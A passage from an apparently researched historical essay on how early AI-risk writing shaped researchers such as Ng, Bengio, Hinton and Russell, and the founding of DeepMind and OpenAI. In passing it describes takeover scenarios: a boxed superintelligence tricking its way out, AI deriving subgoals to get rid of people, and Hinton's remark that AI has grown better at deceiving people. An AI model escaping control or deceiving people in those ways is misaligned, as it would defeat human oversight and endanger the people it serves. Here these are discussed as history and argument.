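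In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher, put the chance that a human-level AI would become vastly superhuman within five years at 1%. When asked whether it was important to make AI provably friendly before building it, he said he thought this was impossible, since people are not provably friendly to one another even after thousands of years of negotiating.

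Kruel's standard questions did not cover the Singularity Institute, so the interviews don't show how many of the 37 had heard of it. A few volunteered an opinion. The computer scientist Peter Gacs had glanced at LessWrong and supposed that Kurzweil's books had inspired it. He said the question about rapid self-improvement "presupposes a particular sci-fi scenario that I do not believe in". Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, looked at the same website and called its goals "extremely important", although he put the chance of extinction through AI this century at 0.01%. He worried that only people who already agreed read such blogs. Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher, thought it essential to make AI friendly but accused the institute of a "monomaniacal" attachment to techniques that made the task impossible.

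Some LessWrong members worried about the impression Kruel was making. One commenter told him that the questions would make him seem uninformed and might mainly leave "the marginal researcher less receptive" to serious arguments. Paul Christiano, later a co-author of "Concrete Problems", also urged care. Another member proposed asking the experts whether they knew of theoretical models such as AIXI, partly to slow down machine learning practitioners, who might suffer from "conceptual myopia". Someone replied that even open-minded machine learning researchers tended to find AIXI silly, so the question would only mark Kruel as an outsider.

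The worry was reasonable. Peter Bentley of University College London called the discussion "a little silly" and told Kruel that his pot plant was more likely to take over the world. One reader thought he had replied the way a climate scientist replies to a climate change denier. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute, presented two of the interviews in *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI* as helping to dispel misconceptions about AI. But none of the interviewees quoted here said that the emails, or anything on LessWrong, had made him think worse of the subject. Bentley argued that AI was not yet as clever as a frog and that humans were the dangerous species, and he would presumably have said so to anyone who asked.

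### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to Baidu, the Chinese search company. He made it in a February 2015 interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*. Siegel (2015) linked to the interview on the website Robohub on 27 February, under the same title.

Ng said that he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In hundreds of years, he said, people might be dying of pollution on Mars, and someone might ask how he could not care about them. He answered that it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he could see no path to it from the software that he and his colleagues were writing.

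Ng gave a technical reason for expecting a long wait. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had processed nearly all the parallel texts in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of them. He inferred that humans learn by a very different method, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". When the interviewer asked whether he expected sentient machines within forty years, he didn't say.

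Later versions were shorter and harsher. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng told a conference in San Francisco in March 2016 that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". In 2015 he had explained what he chose to work on, but the 2016 version is about what anybody should worry about, and it makes the worry sound foolish. He added that he did not object to other people forming committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it".

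The interviewer introduced the Mars remark as a response to Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, "people who are not intimately familiar with today's technologies". Ng mentioned no book or blog, and he talked about sentience and evil, which the arguments in the early writing do not require. Omohundro's argument about drives and Bostrom's paperclip factory both concern machines that are not malicious. Musk had recommended *Superintelligence* six months earlier, so Ng may have been answering a simplified version of Bostrom that reached him through Musk and the newspapers. But Musk had been talking about *The Terminator* before the book came out, and Hawking could have concluded that machines might surpass people without reading LessWrong. The remark is good evidence of how a leading researcher regarded the subject in 2015, but it does little to show that the early writing caused that view.

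On LessWrong, the discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI) was mostly good-tempered. Several commenters said that Ng had only admitted to not knowing how to work on the problem productively, and they thought that was fair. The person who posted the interview worried that, after a run of good press, Ng's remark could push the subject back a little towards being a "weird problem only weird people will spend time worrying about".

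Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who had publicly agreed with Bostrom, answered Ng in *Human Compatible* (2019). *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from the book, makes two objections. First, when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. Second, Ng's Mars analogy relies on our sense that we would never try to move billions of people there, whereas governments and companies are already spending heavily on making AI more capable. Russell thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what we would breathe or drink there.

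Russell's first objection is right, but it doesn't fully answer Ng's point. Ng said he did not yet know how to do useful work on the problem, whereas with an asteroid, engineers would know roughly where to start. The more persuasive answer was to show him research he would recognise as productive, and "Concrete Problems" appeared a little over three months after he turned down the hypothetical committee.

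### LeCun, Etzioni and the AAAI fellows

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then directed AI research at Facebook, made a different objection. Russell quotes him as saying that AI systems have no reason to have self-preservation instincts or jealousy unless people build such emotions into them. This addresses the early writing, whether or not LeCun had read any, because it denies instrumental convergence. Russell replied that self-preservation is a means to almost any objective, so nobody needs to build it in. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Ng, LeCun said in a talk that human-level AI was not near, and that Musk was right to expect important issues when it was. He reportedly added that people should talk about it but not act yet, in part because the public already overestimated the risk.

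In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had sat on the 2008–09 panel, published a survey of AAAI fellows, researchers honoured for their contributions, in *MIT Technology Review*. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Of 193 fellows, 80 replied. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded that the experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. In a comment, one fellow called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI.

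Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A fellow who expected it in thirty years and was very worried would have given the same answer as one who expected it in three hundred and was not worried. They added that Bostrom's argument does not depend on superintelligence being close. There may even be some common ground, since three-quarters of the fellows who replied to Etzioni thought superintelligence would come eventually.

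The comment about Bostrom matters more than the percentages for judging the effect of the early writing because this fellow, unlike Ng or the 2009 panel, personally attacked one of the early writers. But it is one comment among 80 replies, and the person who made it was already senior enough to be a fellow.

By 2025 neither Ng nor LeCun had softened much. In February Ng argued in his newsletter that people should talk about "responsible AI" instead of "AI safety", because the harm depends on how people apply the technology. In November, when a US senator was alarmed by a report of hacking with AI, LeCun told him that people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence were manipulating him. AAAI had moved further. Its 2025 report on the future of AI research has a chapter on AGI, and AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) lists Horvitz and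 Russell among the experts who discussed it on video.

### How the writing could have put researchers off

Safety researchers make many of the same complaints about the early writing. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 of them, between March 2023 and February 2024, what big mistakes their field had made. Nine thought it had relied too much on long theoretical arguments, such as Yudkowsky's in the Sequences and Bostrom's in *Superintelligence*. Eight thought it was too insular, and four thought some of its members pushed views that were too extreme or weird. Several of the complaints were about MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. All 17 participants already took existential risk from AI seriously. They know the field well, but they could describe only objections they had overcome themselves or had seen in other people.

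The association with science fiction comes up most often, including in the 2009 panel, Gacs, and Ng's comment about killer robots. Two of the 17 complained of jargon and sci-fi language, including "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and "HPMOR", the abbreviation for the Harry Potter serial. They said such terms put newcomers off and made the field seem like a cult. Muehlhauser had rated that serial among the institute's best recruiting tools, so it could attract mathematics students while embarrassing professors.

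The thought experiments have a similar problem. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who works on safety, describes a classic LessWrong story in *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*. People may ask a superintelligence only one yes-or-no question a day. The superintelligence works out what the outside world is like from the rounding errors in its own hardware, then tricks its way out. The storytellers assume it is arbitrarily clever, and Krueger says a lot of people take issue with that.

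Superintelligence was a science fiction subject long before 2008, though, and any book about it would have had to contend with that. A Stanford report on AI in 2030, which Russell quotes, contrasts reality with "the movies", not with Bostrom's work. Even Grba (2025), an artist and scholar who criticises speculation about AI, traces that speculation through industry and futurism as well as academic studies of existential risk.

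The arguments were easier to dismiss when they came from people without AI credentials. Ng spoke on behalf of "those of us shipping AI technology". Polhemus (2015) reports in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* that the writer Ramez Naam noted that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI experts and turned to four people who were. Littman, one of the four, told him that "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us" were not realistic. Russell considers this kind of objection weak, since Alan Turing, Marvin Minsky and Norbert Wiener had all raised concerns and nobody could call them unqualified.

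Inexperience could also lead to mistakes that specialists would notice. Alex Turner, one of the 17, objected to Bostrom's warning that a system trained by reinforcement learning would end up "wireheading", or seizing control of its own reward signal. Turner said some trained systems might behave that way, but it isn't an inherent property of the method. A reinforcement learning researcher who read that passage in 2014 would have had a technical reason to trust the rest of the book less.

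Two of the 17 regretted that so much safety research appears only on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Posts there come out faster than journal articles but get less review, and their writers don't benefit from the expertise of the wider machine learning community. Ajeya Cotra, another participant, thought that MIRI had been too secretive about its results, partly for fear of helping others to build more capable AI. One LessWrong contributor had complained about the lack of journal papers during the period. Evan Hubinger, however, defended MIRI's theoretical approach, arguing that there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. He may be right about experiments, but that does not explain why theorists couldn't have sent more of their theory to journals.

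Some of the early writers and their readers also looked down on mainstream research. The remark about conceptual myopia is one example, and when Kruel posted the experts' answers, commenters were so negative about them that somebody asked for restraint. Holly Elmore, one of the 17, suspected the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things their way. Karnofsky's 2012 criticism of MIRI touched on the same attitude. This is probably the weakest explanation, because a researcher had to read LessWrong to feel insulted, and few seem to have read it.

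Press coverage reached far more people. Ng, and Littman in 2015, were responding to famous men in the news, and LeCun, if the commenter summarised him correctly, thought the public's exaggerated fears were a reason not to act yet. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 Asilomar meeting, had warned The New York Times in 2009 that if scientists waited too long to engage the public, the sides would become as entrenched as they had over genetically modified food. The headlines also made the two sides look further apart than they were. According to Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (2015), sceptics and believers both thought that a few bright people should start preliminary work and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, and they differed only in which point they put first.

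The early writers did not choose the photographs of robots, but Bostrom's book and Musk's recommendation of it were part of the reason journalists were calling Ng. The ridicule also lasted. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) begins with a White House press secretary unable to suppress her laughter when asked whether AI might kill everyone. Yet Krueger told the *Big Picture* interviewer that safety researchers were, if anything, too afraid of sensational language, since phrases such as "AI might take over" get attention and state the concern clearly.

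### Did it keep anyone away?

Dismissing a subject is different from staying out of it because of how its advocates write. None of the researchers in this section says they might have worked on it but were put off by the people promoting it. Ng's reason for not wanting to sit on a committee was that the problem lay centuries away. Hayes thought the whole idea ludicrous, and a more polite presentation would probably not have changed his mind.

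The closest thing to such testimony comes from Neel Nanda, whose low opinion of alignment research helped keep him away for years. But he objected to the research, and his opinion only delayed his entry into the field. Karnofsky's contacts in machine learning spoke of colleagues who were afraid of looking unserious, which is second-hand evidence of the effect the critics describe. But Karnofsky named nobody and did not say whether the fear came from the early writing or from the older stigma attached to AGI.

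Researchers' silence about whether the writing made the subject look unserious is weak evidence, because selection bias hides the people most likely to say that it did. Those who did speak publicly may have preferred to say the problem was far off, because that was a more respectable reason than disliking its advocates. But several of them were willing to be rude, and someone who tells an interviewer that a pot plant is more dangerous than AI is probably not hiding a harsher opinion to be polite.

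Littman explained himself most fully in *Conversation with Michael Littman (2017)*, where an interviewer asked why he placed no value on long-term safety work. He said that human-level AI was many conceptual breakthroughs away, so nobody could work productively on controlling it yet. He also worried that the AI risk community was drawing conclusions that were consistent with one another but untested against the world. Asked whether he meant MIRI, he said that its work was an example of the approach he distrusted, though he was not trying to single it out. His main reason was that human-level AI was far off, but his second was a criticism of how the early writers and their successors worked, and it seems to have lowered his opinion of the whole enterprise. In *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), a podcast from the Canadian AI institute Amii, he was still telling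 people not to be afraid, because "programs are not in charge".

The interviewer also asked about "Concrete Problems", which Littman had skimmed. He said that getting better at specifying what we care about was a great research problem and that he was working on it himself. He thought it useful for present-day technology but saw no connection with controlling a future superintelligence. "Concrete Problems" treats the same problem as part of AI safety, so the early writing may have lost the field Littman's support without much reducing his contribution to its research.

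## The case that progress in AI, not the writing, changed researchers' minds

Ng, Littman and many of the experts who answered Kruel ignored the subject because they thought human-level AI was too far off. If that was their real reason, the early writing could hardly have won them over, however good it was. They would change their minds when AI systems became good enough to make the danger look close. On this third view, the writing neither attracted nor put off many established researchers, and its admirers and critics both overestimate its effect.

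If progress in AI changed researchers' minds, they should trace the change to something a machine did, not something they read. They should also have known the argument beforehand without being persuaded, because otherwise they might have changed their minds on first hearing it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, fit this description well, but Stuart Russell fits it less clearly.

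### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio gives the fullest account in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had been a researcher since 1986, and for most of that time he gave little thought to misuse of his work because his results seemed so far from human abilities.

Bengio had heard of the danger. In June 2023 he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that the topic had interested him for about a decade, or since roughly when Barrat's and Bostrom's books appeared. A LessWrong member recalls raising it with him even earlier, in a comment on the site's copy of Bengio's essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. The member had read the Sequences by then, but "existential risk" was not yet a common term. Bengio jokingly asked whether the questioner was a journalist, then gave a hedged answer that AI was still very far from such concerns.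 This is one person's admittedly vague memory, but it agrees with what Bengio says about himself.

He also read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019, closely enough to evaluate it. He says he understood the argument intellectually but did not take in what it meant for him or his career. He still believed that AI research was on a good course and needed only adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and his laboratory's systems were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He also reasoned that it would be hard to design safety measures for AI so far off, because it would probably work quite differently from current systems. He was glad some people studied safety, and carried on with his own work.

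Russell was a senior AI professor and wrote soberly, so his book had few of the faults that critics find in the early writing. It did not change what Bengio worked on either, so a more polite tone on LessWrong probably would not have done so in 2010.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed anyway, because the system had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at deliberate reasoning. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental in the design and had only used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. But several researchers, including Bengio, had argued that such systems lacked ingredients needed for reasoning, and he had spent over two years on a method that might supply them. He cut his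 estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Bengio says his concern grew gradually over that winter and spring. He signed an open letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he added that he had learned a lot more about the field since taking his public stand. Much of his reading therefore came after the shock, as the third view predicts.

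Bengio blames his delay on the apparent distance of the threat and his own reluctance to consider it, not on the tone of earlier warnings. He writes of "looking the other way", and says that researchers who think of their work as good for humanity find it painful to consider that it might be greatly destructive, so they take comfort in reassuring arguments. He told Time that it was like learning that you had been building a bomb. His one remark about manner applies to both sides. He thinks that certainty of doom and ridiculing other people's views as science fiction are both incompatible with an open mind. People who have changed sides are often hard on their former selves, so he may exaggerate the evasion. But many of his colleagues also thought the threat was distant, so he has no need to invent that part of his explanation.

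He has since done more than agree that the problem matters. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that does safety research, so he counts as a recruit in the full sense, and an unusually valuable one.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton had heard the argument from Bostrom in person. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes the two men talking at a Royal Society meeting in London that year. Hinton said that he did not expect AI before 2070 and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he still did the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but in truth the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton replied that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

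Eight years before he warned the public, Hinton accepted much of Bostrom's conclusion, but he thought it lay more than fifty years off and did nothing about it. In 2023 he told the journalist Lazarus, writing for The Spectator, that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". His earlier worries were about uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons and fake news. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, remembers Hinton as an enthusiast for neural networks and thinks it took decades for their implications to fully strike him.

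Hinton has given two reasons for his change of mind. One was that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a test of real understanding. He told PBS in 2023 that he had used PaLM "a year or two ago", so this was before ChatGPT.

The other reason came from his last project at Google, which he described in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). He wanted to run large language models on analog hardware that would use about 30 watts instead of megawatts. While working on this, he noticed that identical copies of a digital model can each read a different part of the data and work out how their connections should change. The copies then pool the changes, so each one learns from what all of them have read. They can share trillions of bits this way, whereas people have to pass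 on what they know in sentences, and Bengio puts the rate of speech at 39 bits a second. For fifty years Hinton had assumed that AI would improve by becoming more like the brain. Early in 2023 he decided that digital models had an advantage no brain could have, and that machines would overtake people sooner than he had thought.

Around March 2023 Hinton began talking to people who were already frightened of AI, including Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at Toronto. He says they encouraged him to go public. He left Google at the end of April. He was 75 and meant to retire anyway, but he also wanted to speak freely. He became a public advocate and, judging by his interviews, has not taken up safety research, so his influence lies mainly in persuading others.

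Hinton is as ready as Bengio to blame himself. In a 2025 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that he had been slow to see that machines might become smarter than people, and that others had recognised the risk twenty years earlier. He did not name them, though Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both writing about it by then. He explained that the neural networks of twenty or thirty years ago were so primitive that the worry seemed silly. Later in the interview, he described Yudkowsky as sure that AI will wipe everyone out. Hinton called that position extreme, and said the same of LeCun's confidence that people will always stay in control. His own guess was a 10 to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

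In a historical interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton also said that the people calling the danger science fiction when he left Google were "good old fashioned AI people", meaning researchers who built AI from logic and symbols and thought that language models understood nothing. They had been his rivals for most of his career, so his explanation is a little convenient. It also leaves out LeCun, who was on Hinton's side of that rivalry and also dismissed the danger. But in these interviews Hinton does not suggest that bloggers or futurists had made the subject embarrassing.

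His later statements follow the same pattern. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported him saying he was probably more worried than in 2023, because AI had progressed faster than he expected, notably at reasoning and deceiving people. On a podcast in June 2026, extracted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he again named chatbots that understood jokes as one of two things that had shown him the danger. Over three years he has mentioned a conversation with worried colleagues, a joke and a point about hardware, but he has not mentioned a book.

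### What progress does not explain

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had also heard the argument long before he acted on it. He knew Yudkowsky, and in 2008 he argued on his blog that the singularity was far off. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, he announced there that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. Later that year he explained that he had held back because he thought researchers needed either experiments or an agreed mathematical theory to make progress, and alignment had offered neither. Large language models gave them something to experiment on. Aaronson's obstacle was much the same as Ng's. Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher who has discussed the subject with many academics, also found that these conversations became easier as AI systems improved.

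Tom Mitchell, who sat on the 2009 AAAI panel, had a technical reason for taking human-level AI more seriously. He told The New Yorker in 2015 that human-level AI was very far away if the brain was a collection of a million separate tricks, but might be much closer if the brain relied on a couple of dozen general mechanisms. Computer vision, he said, had turned out not to need the million tricks. He no longer felt, as he had twenty-five years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in what researchers knew.

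The same progress did not change every researcher's mind. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher, predicted that it would take at least twenty years of basic research before a machine could describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a program that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told The New Yorker that the program was only making automatic associations and did not understand what it saw. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not alarm LeCun in 2023 either. Hinton told Digital Watch that a main difference between them was that he thought such systems were already intelligent, while LeCun thought a cat was more intelligent.

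A defender of the third view can accept this and say that people are moved by how capable they believe the systems to be. But that weakens the view, because beliefs about capability depend on prior ideas as well as on the systems. The timing of Hinton's and Bengio's warnings is also hard for the view to explain. Hinton supervised the students who built AlexNet, and he was probably among the first to understand what it meant for machine vision. If progress alone were enough to alarm researchers, one might have expected him to raise the alarm in 2012. He and Bengio waited another ten years, until AI systems could hold a conversation.

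### Stuart Russell

Russell, by contrast, changed course when deep learning was best known for labelling photographs and playing Atari games. He had long been thinking about the question. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, his textbook with Peter Norvig, has been the standard introduction to the field since 1995, and its first edition had a section headed "What if we do succeed?" In the third edition, published at the end of 2009, they discussed the early writing, including Omohundro's suggestion that even a harmless-looking chess program could pose a risk to society and Yudkowsky's case for designing friendliness into an AI from the start while allowing for mistakes in the design.

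The early writing reached the field's main textbook within about two years, in a few sentences near the end. A generation of students could have read about it there, but few seem to have taken notice. Russell's own research did not change direction at that point, and because he wrote the book with Norvig, the passage does not prove that Russell himself had read Yudkowsky.

The turn came about four years later. In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls a 2013 lecture to a general audience at a London art gallery, where he considered candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future. They included the end of ageing and a visit by aliens, and he chose the arrival of superintelligent AI. He says this publicly committed him to the view that his own field might endanger his species. In spring 2014 he published an article with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek that warned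 against complacency about superintelligent machines. *Superintelligence* appeared that summer, so it did not prompt Russell's concern, though he may have known Bostrom's argument from earlier papers.

The New Yorker interviewed him in 2015 and described him as one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters in AI. One of the two kinds of reason he gave was progress. He said "pretty much everyone" he had been talking to among researchers of his generation had seen advances they did not expect. His example was a film of a four-legged robot that regains its balance after its designer kicks it. Researchers had considered this kind of movement very difficult and had made slow progress on it, until "all of a sudden" the problem was solved.

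The other reason came from the history of physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that the remaining breakthroughs in AI could also come overnight, and noted that companies were spending billions to find them. He added that Bostrom and others had described problems that superintelligence might cause and that, as far as he knew, nobody had shown the problems were not real.

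The robot example supports the third view, but the Szilard story does not. A researcher who waits for capable systems before worrying is doing what Rutherford did, and Russell told the story to warn AI researchers against that. He thought a sound argument with no good answer was reason enough to start work while the systems were still weak, and he considered Bostrom's to be such an argument.

Russell's background may explain why he needed less evidence than Hinton did. His textbook defines AI as the study of rational agents, which choose the actions they expect to best achieve their objectives, and the early writers made nearly the same assumption about a superintelligence. Someone who had taught that definition for twenty years could easily see the problem with giving a very capable agent a slightly mistaken objective. Hinton and Bengio were training networks to recognise patterns, and those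 programs had no objectives that seemed worrying.

### What the late converts took from the early writing

People who credit the early writing can reply to the third view that progress persuaded researchers that powerful AI was close, but not necessarily that it would be dangerous. Researchers needed an argument for the danger, and by 2023 the early writers and their successors had spent fifteen years developing one. If so, researchers who became worried late should be using the early writers' ideas, even when they credit a chatbot with changing their minds.

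Bengio's August 2023 essay offers only indirect evidence that the earlier writing influenced him. He does not name Yudkowsky, Omohundro or Bostrom. He cites Russell's book, a talk by Hinton, and Allan Dafoe, who had passed on a remark by Szilard about caution. But Russell discusses Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments at length in *Human Compatible*, and Dafoe had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Bengio also thanks David Krueger for help with the essay, and the letter Bengio signed came from Tallinn and Krakovna's Future of Life Institute.

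Hinton's argument resembles the superintelligence writing more closely, but where he got it is less clear. In September 2026 he explained how humanity could end even if nobody intended harm. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his reasoning that an AI system cares mainly about achieving whatever goal people give it, and "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". This is instrumental convergence, almost as Omohundro put it in 2008. Hinton could have got the idea from Bostrom in 2015 or from colleagues in 2023, or worked it out himself, since AI researchers have talked about subgoals for as long as they have written planning programs.

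Something close to what Hinton realised about hardware in 2023 had been in print since 2014. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists the advantages that digital minds would have over brains, including making exact copies and sharing what they know by exchanging data. The argument carried no weight with Hinton until he came upon it through his own engineering problem, with working systems to compare against the brain. His case illustrates what the third view gets right, which is that a researcher can have an argument available for years and still need a working machine to take it seriously.

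Critics of the prepared-ground argument can also say that the central idea of the superintelligence writing is much older than 2008. A New Statesman article about Hinton mentions Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control. Hinton could have drawn his favourite argument, that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, from Turing alone. Without the writing of 2008–2014, he would probably have become alarmed at about the same time and said much the same things in public.

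Bengio's case is less clear-cut. He went from looking for flaws in ChatGPT to signing the letter in about four months, which was quick for someone who had spent his life assuming the opposite. It helped that he had already read a careful book on the subject, that he had colleagues who knew it, and that an organisation had a letter ready to sign. He might have worked out the problem of control on his own, but it would probably have taken him longer, and he would have found far fewer people to discuss it with.

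## Whether recruits who went on to build advanced AI count as a success

OpenAI made the chatbot that alarmed Bengio, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, says Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start the company. He also credits Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding. If Altman is right, the early writing helped to found two of the companies that have done most to bring superintelligence closer, an outcome its authors feared. The same companies hired many of the first safety researchers. People could therefore agree on who read what and still disagree about whether the writing helped.

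### Legg, Hassabis and Thiel

Shane Legg got his belief in AGI from Ray Kurzweil rather than Yudkowsky. He told the podcaster Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed it around 2001 after reading one of Kurzweil's books. He reasoned that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, giving researchers ever more reason to find algorithms that could use them. He expected that by the 2020s they could train a system on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. He therefore put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, and he told TIME in 2023 that he had not changed his mind. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he started a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter.

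His worry about AGI is nearly as old. In *System Two Safety*, a talk from December 2023, Legg (2023) said he had been thinking about AGI safety for about twenty years, so he started before the Sequences. Yudkowsky had already founded the Singularity Institute, so Legg may have learned of the danger from him, but not from anything published between 2008 and 2014.

In 2009 Legg wrote on his blog that, from the outside, the institute seemed to think AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct system, could be safe. He thought relying on a single project was almost certain to fail. He preferred an organisation that would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background until one team got close to AGI. Legg agreed with the institute that AGI was dangerous, but his own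 solution meant building it.

Also in 2009, while a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer who had turned to neuroscience. They met at a lecture on AI safety, according to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises an interview with Sebastian Mallaby about his history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis.

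Millicosm's *Book Review* retells Mallaby's account, in which Hassabis and Legg then went to America to look for money. Legg, who knew the circle around Kurzweil, Hutter and Yudkowsky, took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced them both to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who invested. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also says, more vaguely, that Yudkowsky played a role in connecting the founders with their first funder.

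*Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, reports that Thiel liked investing in DeepMind partly because it was contrarian. The low reputation of AGI, which kept professors away, had therefore helped attract the investor DeepMind needed. By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012, with some justification.

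Yudkowsky helped DeepMind more through a conference and an introduction than through anything he wrote, and Mallaby says Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Still, the people at that conference had come together because of the writing and the institute. DeepMind might have found money elsewhere, but in 2010 few investors would have considered a company whose stated aim was AGI. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, had also become interested in the subject through Yudkowsky.

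### Altman and the founding of OpenAI

In February 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. That December he, Musk, Ilya Sutskever and several others announced OpenAI.

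On 3 February 2023, Altman posted that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us" interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), which reproduces the post, treats it as a reply to Yudkowsky's warnings that people like Altman were about to doom humanity. Altman may have thanked him partly to annoy him, so the post may not be careful history.

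Mallaby's account supports what Altman wrote about DeepMind's funding. Altman's claim about getting people interested is too vague to check, though it is wrong about Legg and probably right about some others. In a 2011 conversation with Holden Karnofsky (GiveWell, 2011), Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he called the lead AGI developer at Google, urging other AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Looks was already building AGI, so his remark shows only that Yudkowsky had an audience among the few people who were.

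Altman is the only source for the claim about OpenAI. The Spectator repeats it without adding another source. In an essay written almost nine years after OpenAI's founding, Altman said that he and his colleagues started it because they believed AGI was possible, might be the most important technology in history, and ought to benefit everyone.

Mallaby puts more weight on rivalry. Musk, who owned a small stake in DeepMind, tried to buy the company in early 2014 but lost to Google. He was also upset that Google's co-founder Larry Page thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Hassabis invited Musk to join a committee that would oversee DeepMind's work, and it met at Musk's company SpaceX. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there and, in Mallaby's words, later used them "to double-cross" Hassabis. This account is probably close to Hassabis's own view,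 because Mallaby talked with him for more than thirty hours, according to CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works.

The two explanations are more compatible than they seem. Musk's anger at losing DeepMind makes more sense if whoever controls AGI may control everything else, a possibility Bostrom's book argues for at length. Musk was worried before he read the book, but it seems to have mattered to Altman, judging by his blog. Yudkowsky also helped DeepMind find its first investor, and without DeepMind Musk would have had no such rival to chase. The early writing probably contributed to the founding of OpenAI, mainly through Bostrom, but only Altman's word supports calling its role "critical".

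### Heresy as a hiring filter

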